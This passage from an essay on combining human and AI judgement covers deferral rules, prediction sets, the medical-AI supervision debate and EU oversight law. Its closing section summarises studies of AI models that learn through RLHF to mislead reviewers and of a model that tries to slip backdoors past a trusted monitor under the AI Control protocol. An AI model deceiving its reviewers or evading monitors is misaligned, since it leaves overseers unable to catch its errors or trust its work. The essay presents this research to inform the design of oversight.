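| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 83.5% |

Perfect routing beats the AI by 5 points, but the gain disappears if the rule misroutes about three cases in ten. Most of the loss comes from routine cases sent to people by mistake. Routine cases outnumber the others four to one, so even a small error rate sends people many cases that the AI handles better.

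#### Learning the rule from past cases

An obvious rule is to defer whenever the AI is unsure. That ignores how well the person would do. If a case is hard for everyone, sending it to a person costs time and gains nothing. Researchers therefore developed *learning to defer*, which trains the AI and the routing rule together on cases where the person's answer and the right answer are both known. In the form associated with Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2017), training minimises the average over those cases of

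(1 − s) × (AI's loss) + s × (person's loss + c),

where s is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI keeps it, and c is the cost of the person's time. If the loss simply counts errors, the best rule sends a case to the person whenever their chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than c.

Training the AI together with the rule that routes cases to a human changes the AI as well as the routing. The AI's mistakes on deferred cases no longer count, so training can focus on the cases it will keep. An AI trained this way may score worse when tested alone but still lead to better decisions when combined with a human.

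The formula is hard to optimise directly when it counts errors, because a tiny change in the model usually changes no decisions, so the training process gets no indication of how to improve the model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with a smooth approximation. Their model has "ask the person" as an extra possible answer and learns to give it when the person tends to be right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method leads to the best rule.

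Deferral beat both parties in Hemmer and colleagues' image-classification experiment, but it has two weaknesses that more training data of the same kind won't fix. The rule can use only the data available to the AI, so it can't recognise a broken-leg case when the decisive fact is missing from that data. It also depends on people doing as well on the deferred cases as they did when the rule was trained, but people who receive only the difficult cases may tire or lose practice on the ordinary ones.

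### Letting the AI narrow the options

With a prediction set, the AI rules out the unlikely answers and a person chooses among the rest. For instance, the AI might narrow 16 possible labels for a photograph to "cat, dog or bear".

Conformal prediction is a method that sets the length of the list. Developers take past cases with known answers and record the score the AI gave the right answer in each. They then find a cutoff that 95% of those scores exceed. For a new case, every label that scores above the cutoff goes on the list. If new cases resemble the old ones, the right answer will be on the list about 95% of the time. Blurred pictures get longer lists than easy ones.

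If people have to choose from the list, their accuracy is

J = (chance that the right answer is on the list) × (chance that the person then picks it).

Suppose an AI's first choice is right 80% of the time and unaided people are right 75% of the time. If the AI instead offers a list of options that includes the right answer in 95% of cases, and people pick it in 88% of those cases, they reach 83.6% accuracy, which is better than either alone. Longer lists could easily erase this gain. If including the right answer 99% of the time required lists so long that people then picked it only 80% of the time, accuracy would fall to 79.2%, just below the AI alone.

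In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) had 2,751 people label images using lists of suggested labels. People who had to choose from the list did better than people who could also choose something else. Choosing outside the list helps only when the right answer is missing from it, and people seem to have done so too often when the right answer was there.

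Clinicians made the same mistake with Meehl's formulas. Limiting people to the list prevents it by making some overrides impossible, but also guarantees a wrong answer whenever the list omits the right one. That may be fine for sorting photographs, but doctors should probably be able to say so when they can see that the list is wrong.

### Training the AI for the team

Another approach keeps a person in charge and trains the AI to give advice that person will accept, rather than changing the procedure as the designs above do. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) starts from research suggesting that people lose trust in an AI when it contradicts them on cases they feel sure about, and may then ignore it on cases where they need help.

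In one simple model, a confident person keeps their own answer, and an unsure person follows the AI with probability r, where r is how often the AI agrees with them on the cases they are confident about. Suppose unsure people are right half the time and the AI is right on 90% of the same cases. If the AI contradicts them on 30% of the cases they feel sure of, r is 0.7 and their accuracy when unsure is 78%. If it contradicts them on only 5%, r is 0.95 and their accuracy when unsure rises to 88%, even though the AI's advice on the unsure cases hasn't changed.

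Under this rule, a single model has to match people's answers where they are confident and give the right answer where they aren't, and training it for one tends to make it worse at the other. The researchers therefore trained two models. The "aligned" model imitates people's answers on the cases they feel sure about, and the "complementary" model learns the right answers on the rest. For each image, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident.

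The test used images of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which are harder for them. Unaided people were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI giving the advice | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, the more confident advises | 82.6% | 75.1% |

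The paper's "up to 9%" improvement is relative to the 69.1% that people reached with the standard AI, a difference of 6 percentage points. The result is augmentation without synergy, because the two-model system would have scored 7.5 points higher if nobody could overrule it.

The second column shows synergy between two AIs. Two models that are each right about 61% of the time reach 82.6% together when the less confident one defers to the other, because each is accurate on one kind of image and more confident on that kind. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, following the more confident party isn't guaranteed to work, but it worked very well here because the researchers trained the two models on different cases. They also stopped training all the models early, at about human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute, so a fully trained standard model might do as well as the pair.

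Real people took part only in a pilot, in which they labelled 500 images and gave 4,644 answers. The researchers used those answers to simulate people's judgements and confidence on the other images, and used the rule above to determine when the simulated people accepted advice. No real person saw the advice. The researchers assumed that agreement leads people to trust the AI in this way, so the results can't show whether it does.

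A test with real people should also look for side effects, because the aligned model learns people's confident mistakes along with their right answers. This is harmless in the simulation, where confident people ignore the advice anyway. But a real person who is wrong and gets the same answer from the AI may become more certain and stop checking, much as the radiologists counted the same evidence twice.

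### Making people think before they see the advice

The easiest change is to redesign the screen so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer, which is called *cognitive forcing*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

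People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they disliked the designs, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people most likely to accept advice without checking it may gain the least.

Forcing people to think is a remedy for over-reliance on the AI, which is often a smaller problem than under-reliance when the AI is the better party. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, only the person was right in 13% of cases, and people gave up their right answer in a fifth of those. Preventing all of these errors would have raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Only the AI was right in another 21% of cases, and people rejected its advice in two-thirds of those. Preventing these errors would have raised accuracy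 by about 14 points.

Asking people to commit to an answer first could make this second problem worse, since they then have a position to defend. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored slightly higher than those who answered first. Deciding first still has the advantage of leaving a record of what the person thought before the AI influenced them.

Telling people to accept more advice isn't a complete answer either. In those datasets, people accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which implies that they can barely tell the two apart. Under the signal detection model that Berger and colleagues use, someone comparing one right and one wrong piece of contrary advice would find the right one more convincing only about 62% of the time. Pushing people to accept more advice would therefore raise both rates. That helps if the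 AI is much better than they are, but it moves them closer to copying it.

### What each design needs to know

Every design that beats both the human and the AI working alone relies on some knowledge of when each is right. The designs differ in how much of that knowledge they need and how soon an organisation can get it.

| Design | What it needs to know | When that is available |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling with learned weights | How accurate each member has been | After a few hundred cases with known answers; equal weights also worked fairly well without them |
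| Second person breaks the tie | That people are reasonably accurate and don't share too many of the AI's errors | The rule can start at once, but checking whether it beats the AI needs known answers |
| Deferral | Which party is better on which kinds of case | After people and the AI have answered the same cases separately, and again when either changes |
| Prediction sets | How often the list includes the right answer, and how well people choose from it | The first from past cases, the second only from a trial with people |
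| AI trained for the team | When people feel sure, and how the AI's advice changes their trust | The first from a pilot, the second only once people have used the AI |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Whether people accept too much advice or reject too much | After a trial that records their first answers |

Much of this information comes from a period in which people and the AI judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The British screening sites that ran Google's AI on new mammograms without letting it affect care were already collecting half of it. A hospital that shows staff the AI's answers from the first day can't tell what they would have decided alone.

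The right answers are often harder to get than the judgements. A forecaster may have them within weeks, while a breast-screening programme has to wait about two years to learn which cancers it missed. A court can't train a deferral rule on its own records without correcting for the missing outcomes of the people it jailed. By the time slow results arrive, the organisation may have replaced the AI, and the record of the old AI's strengths may not apply to the new one. The tie-break rule is attractive in those settings because it can run without that record, but the organisation then won't know whether the AI would have done just as well alone.

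## What is human review for if it lowers accuracy?

Human review can be worth keeping even if it lowers average accuracy. A reviewer might prevent a few disastrous errors while adding many small ones, or do something accuracy doesn't measure, such as answering to a patient for the decision. But a reviewer who can't spot the AI's errors provides few of these benefits, and some of them don't require a person to check every case.

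Doctors argued about this in the late summer of 2026, after *JAMA* published an article questioning whether they should supervise medical AI at all.

### The argument against supervision

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal make an argument with three steps:

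1. AI already matches or beats doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving and doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. Once AI is good enough at a task, requiring a doctor to supervise it will therefore make care worse.

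They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

Their evidence of AI's ability comes mostly from written cases and simulated patients. Medical Economics reports that doctors judging 159 simulated consultations approved of how Google's AMIE system drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. But in one trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, compared with more than 56 days with standard care.

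Those who argue that supervision makes a better AI worse cite the pooled experiments and research on algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one, unless the doctor is extremely selective about when to do so.

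Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Both could profit if regulators allow care without a supervising doctor. Curai still has a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Prasad, an oncologist who finds the article's central claim plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. This is a good reason to be equally wary of the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents the doctors whose work is at stake.

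The four authors also acknowledge that most of the evidence is simulated, that language models can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and that some recent studies found doctors alone as good as AI or better. Surgery and childbirth still need human hands. Emanuel adds that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks, which is hard to reconcile with giving AI the tasks that maintain doctors' skills.

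### Which premises survive the replies?

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians..."*, Ranji objects that the cited studies mostly measure steps in care, such as gathering information or following guidelines, rather than whether patients get better. He points to a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The trial didn't test AI alone, because clinicians decided what to do with its advice, but it does show that better documentation, and perhaps better decisions, don't always improve patients' health.

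*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler to Wachter's criticism. They quote him as accepting that AI will often beat doctors if someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he questions who will gather those facts. He cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues in which language models named relevant conditions in about 95% of written cases, but laypeople using the same models did so in fewer than 35%.

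Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were relaying somebody else's symptoms from a script, and that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would have told the AI so. This criticism is fair, although real patients also leave out facts they don't know are important.

Their best counter-evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits, in which an AI questioned the patient and suggested treatment before a doctor took over. Expert raters judged 77% of the AI's recommendations optimal and 2.8% potentially harmful, compared with 67% and 4.6% of the doctors' final ones. But the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the doctors had looked at its suggestions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that an AI can gather facts from patients than that supervision made its decisions worse.

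The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, gives a different reply in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, saying that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes doctors responsible for weighing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's goals. Neither point rules out AI being more accurate at the five tasks.

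In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that choosing treatment has no single correct answer, because real patients differ from the people in trials and may want different things. Departing from the guideline is therefore often good medicine. If so, a study that scores decisions against guidelines will count some good decisions as mistakes.

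But doctors also depart from guidelines for bad reasons. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions had prescriptions for medicines on a standard list of drugs inappropriate for older people. A doctor's override needs a reason that someone else can examine, because otherwise nobody can tell a considered exception from a mistake.

The best-supported claim is that supervision makes a better AI worse. It matches the average result of the pooled experiments, but it doesn't always hold. Most of those experiments let a person accept or reject advice, and some of the other designs did beat a stronger AI. The four authors also cite a review of 52 clinical studies which found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone, but that doesn't mean they did worse. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* gives a fuller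 account of an analysis of 52 studies, in which some teams, but fewer than half, beat both parties.

The claim that AI is better than doctors is well supported for written cases but unproven for most ordinary care. Even if AI is better and human review lowers its accuracy, review harms patients only if the errors reviewers add matter as much as the ones they prevent.

### When lower accuracy costs less

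Suppose a hospital uses an AI on 10,000 cases (all numbers here are invented). The AI makes 100 errors, of which 90 are minor, such as a needless follow-up visit, and 10 are severe, such as a missed heart attack. A reviewer who checks every case catches 8 of the severe errors and 20 of the minor ones, but also changes 150 right answers to wrong ones, all with minor consequences.

| | AI alone | AI with review |
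|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 90 | 220 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Cost of minor errors ($200 each) | $18,000 | $44,000 |
| Cost of severe errors ($50,000 each) | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Reviewer's time ($20 a case) | $0 | $200,000 |
| Total cost | $518,000 | $344,000 |

Review more than doubles the number of errors but cuts the total cost by a third. If accuracy were the only measure, dropping the reviewer would look like the better choice.

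The result depends heavily on the assumption that none of the reviewer's own mistakes are severe. If just 4 of the 150 spoiled answers were severe errors, the total cost with review would be about $543,000, and the hospital would do better with the AI alone. The hospital therefore needs to know how many severe errors its reviewers add as well as how many they catch. In Zeltzer and colleagues' study, the doctors' final recommendations were potentially harmful more often than the AI's, so we shouldn't assume that human errors are mild.

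Reviewing fewer cases could work better still. If all 10 severe errors fell within a recognisable tenth of the cases, such as patients with chest pain, the hospital could review only those 1,000. At the same rates, the reviewer would still catch 8 severe errors but overturn only 15 right answers, and the total cost would fall to about $141,000. Accuracy would barely change. This works like deferral, except that the rule selects cases by the cost of an error as well as by who is more likely to be right.

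### Other things review can do

An AI's accuracy can fall when patients, equipment or coding practices change. The scores of Google's breast-screening AI, for example, shifted at new sites. Somebody has to notice such a fall, but they can do it without checking every case. Suppose a specialist examines a random 200 of the 10,000 cases. If the AI's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the specialist would find about ten errors instead of two. An alarm set at six errors would detect that rise about 94% of the time, and would go off less than 2% of the time if the rate stayed at 1%. The sample would do little to prevent the ten severe errors, because there is an 82% chance that it would contain none of them.

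People affected by a decision may also want to contest it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention and challenge the result. A reviewer who hears only contested cases leaves most of the AI's answers unchanged, and the person appealing may supply a decisive fact that the AI never had. This works for someone who knows they were refused a loan, but badly for a patient with a missed cancer, who has no reason to appeal.

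Of the purposes of human review, Parsons and Rodman emphasise accountability most. They argue that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs options differently from a system that faces no consequences, but that the clinician takes real responsibility only by still reasoning about the decision. Someone who signs 200 AI-written plans an hour can be held responsible for them without making any of them safer.

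Having to answer for a decision can also discourage good overrides. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless after an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Following the AI may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means writing a justification and risking legal liability if the AI turns out to be right. Albright found something similar among bail judges, who seemed to expect less blame for a decision an algorithm had recommended.

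An organisation can instead make people accountable for the limits an AI works within. According to Hindustan Times, in 2025 the American drug regulator cleared UpDoc, a system that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the target and the limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help. The clinician is responsible for the plan but does not approve every dose.

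The hardest job for human review is detecting when a system has been given the wrong aim. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. The predictions were fairly accurate. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Checking the accuracy of the cost predictions could not have revealed this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

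Doctors made the final decision for many of those patients but corrected only a small part of the bias. Researchers found the problem by comparing scores with illness across thousands of records. Reviewing one patient at a time is a poor way to discover that a system was designed for the wrong goal, since each decision can look reasonable by itself.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, policing and courts. The people in charge must be able to:

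- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The oversight measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

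Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for law enforcement and border control. For most systems, random audits or a power to suspend the AI could be part of the required oversight.

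These duties haven't started yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14's requirement about automation bias is reasonable but weak. A reviewer who knows that people over-rely on AI still doesn't know which answers are wrong, and rejecting more advice at random will make decisions less accurate if the AI is good. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, which caused most of the losses in several of the clinical studies. It doesn't require anyone to show that decisions are better with the overseer than without.

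Time is another problem. Nicholson Price, a law professor whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), argues that rushed clinicians have little capacity for the careful oversight that current rules rely on, especially in poorly funded hospitals. A hospital that bought an AI to save time will be reluctant to spend that time checking its output.

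### Green's alternative

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He also found that the policies create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Having an official review an algorithm's score doesn't fix the problem if the algorithm shouldn't influence the decision at all.

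Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

A three-arm study could supply that evidence. The mid-Atlantic city's courts could have used one to learn whether letting judges overrule a risk score was likely to help. A separate analysis of severe errors could address the reasons for keeping review even when it lowers average accuracy. Green's process would also let people question an algorithm's aim before anyone's case depended on it.

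An AI approved in advance may still fail later when conditions change. Green's proposal also concerns government agencies, which answer to the public, so a private hospital or employer would need some other body to examine its evidence. But his basic demand applies to both Emanuel and colleagues and the AMA. Anyone who wants to require supervision or remove it should have to show what it does in the setting where they want the change.

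### Can people review AI with help from AI?

Some AI work is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. One response is to give the reviewer an AI assistant, an approach researchers call *scalable* or *amplified oversight*.

In an early test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted bugs into the code and described them as if they had just found them, so the researchers knew what the errors were. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of human contractors 63% of the time.

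The critic caught more bugs than people did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The contractors helped by filtering out false alarms, much as radiologists did for scans that only the AI had flagged. The critic was from the GPT-4 generation, so newer critics may leave less to filter.

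In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking that used an AI's verdict on a claim when the AI was confident and a person's verdict when it wasn't. This combination was more accurate than either the AI or the person alone. Human review therefore improved accuracy, but only on claims where the AI was unsure.

Giving people an AI assistant improved their verdicts further, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. They relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Seeing the verdict as well as the evidence may have led people to count the same evidence twice, as radiologists did with chest X-rays.

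Debate is another way to help a reviewer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without the debate. Language-model judges reached 76%, so replacing the human with an AI would have lowered accuracy. Newer models may judge much better. The debaters could also quote from the story, whereas many real disputes have no such text to settle them.

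Training can also undermine review. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that training a model on human approval can make it better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, without making it better at the task. Reviewers could then approve more of its answers while catching fewer of its mistakes. An AI critic might be harder to mislead than a person, but one built from the same model may miss the same errors.

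Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) studied deliberate deception in *AI Control*. They assumed a capable model might try to slip hidden flaws, called backdoors, into code. A weaker, trusted model rated how suspicious each program was, and humans audited a small number of the most suspicious ones. This caught far more backdoors than auditing at random.

In that design, the person can help even if the AI is the better programmer on average, because they provide an independent check by someone who isn't colluding with the model, and they look only where that check is most likely to matter. But Greenblatt and colleagues assumed that the auditors would recognise a backdoor when they saw one. An organisation can test that assumption on its own reviewers by planting errors, as OpenAI's contractors did, and counting how many the reviewers catch.
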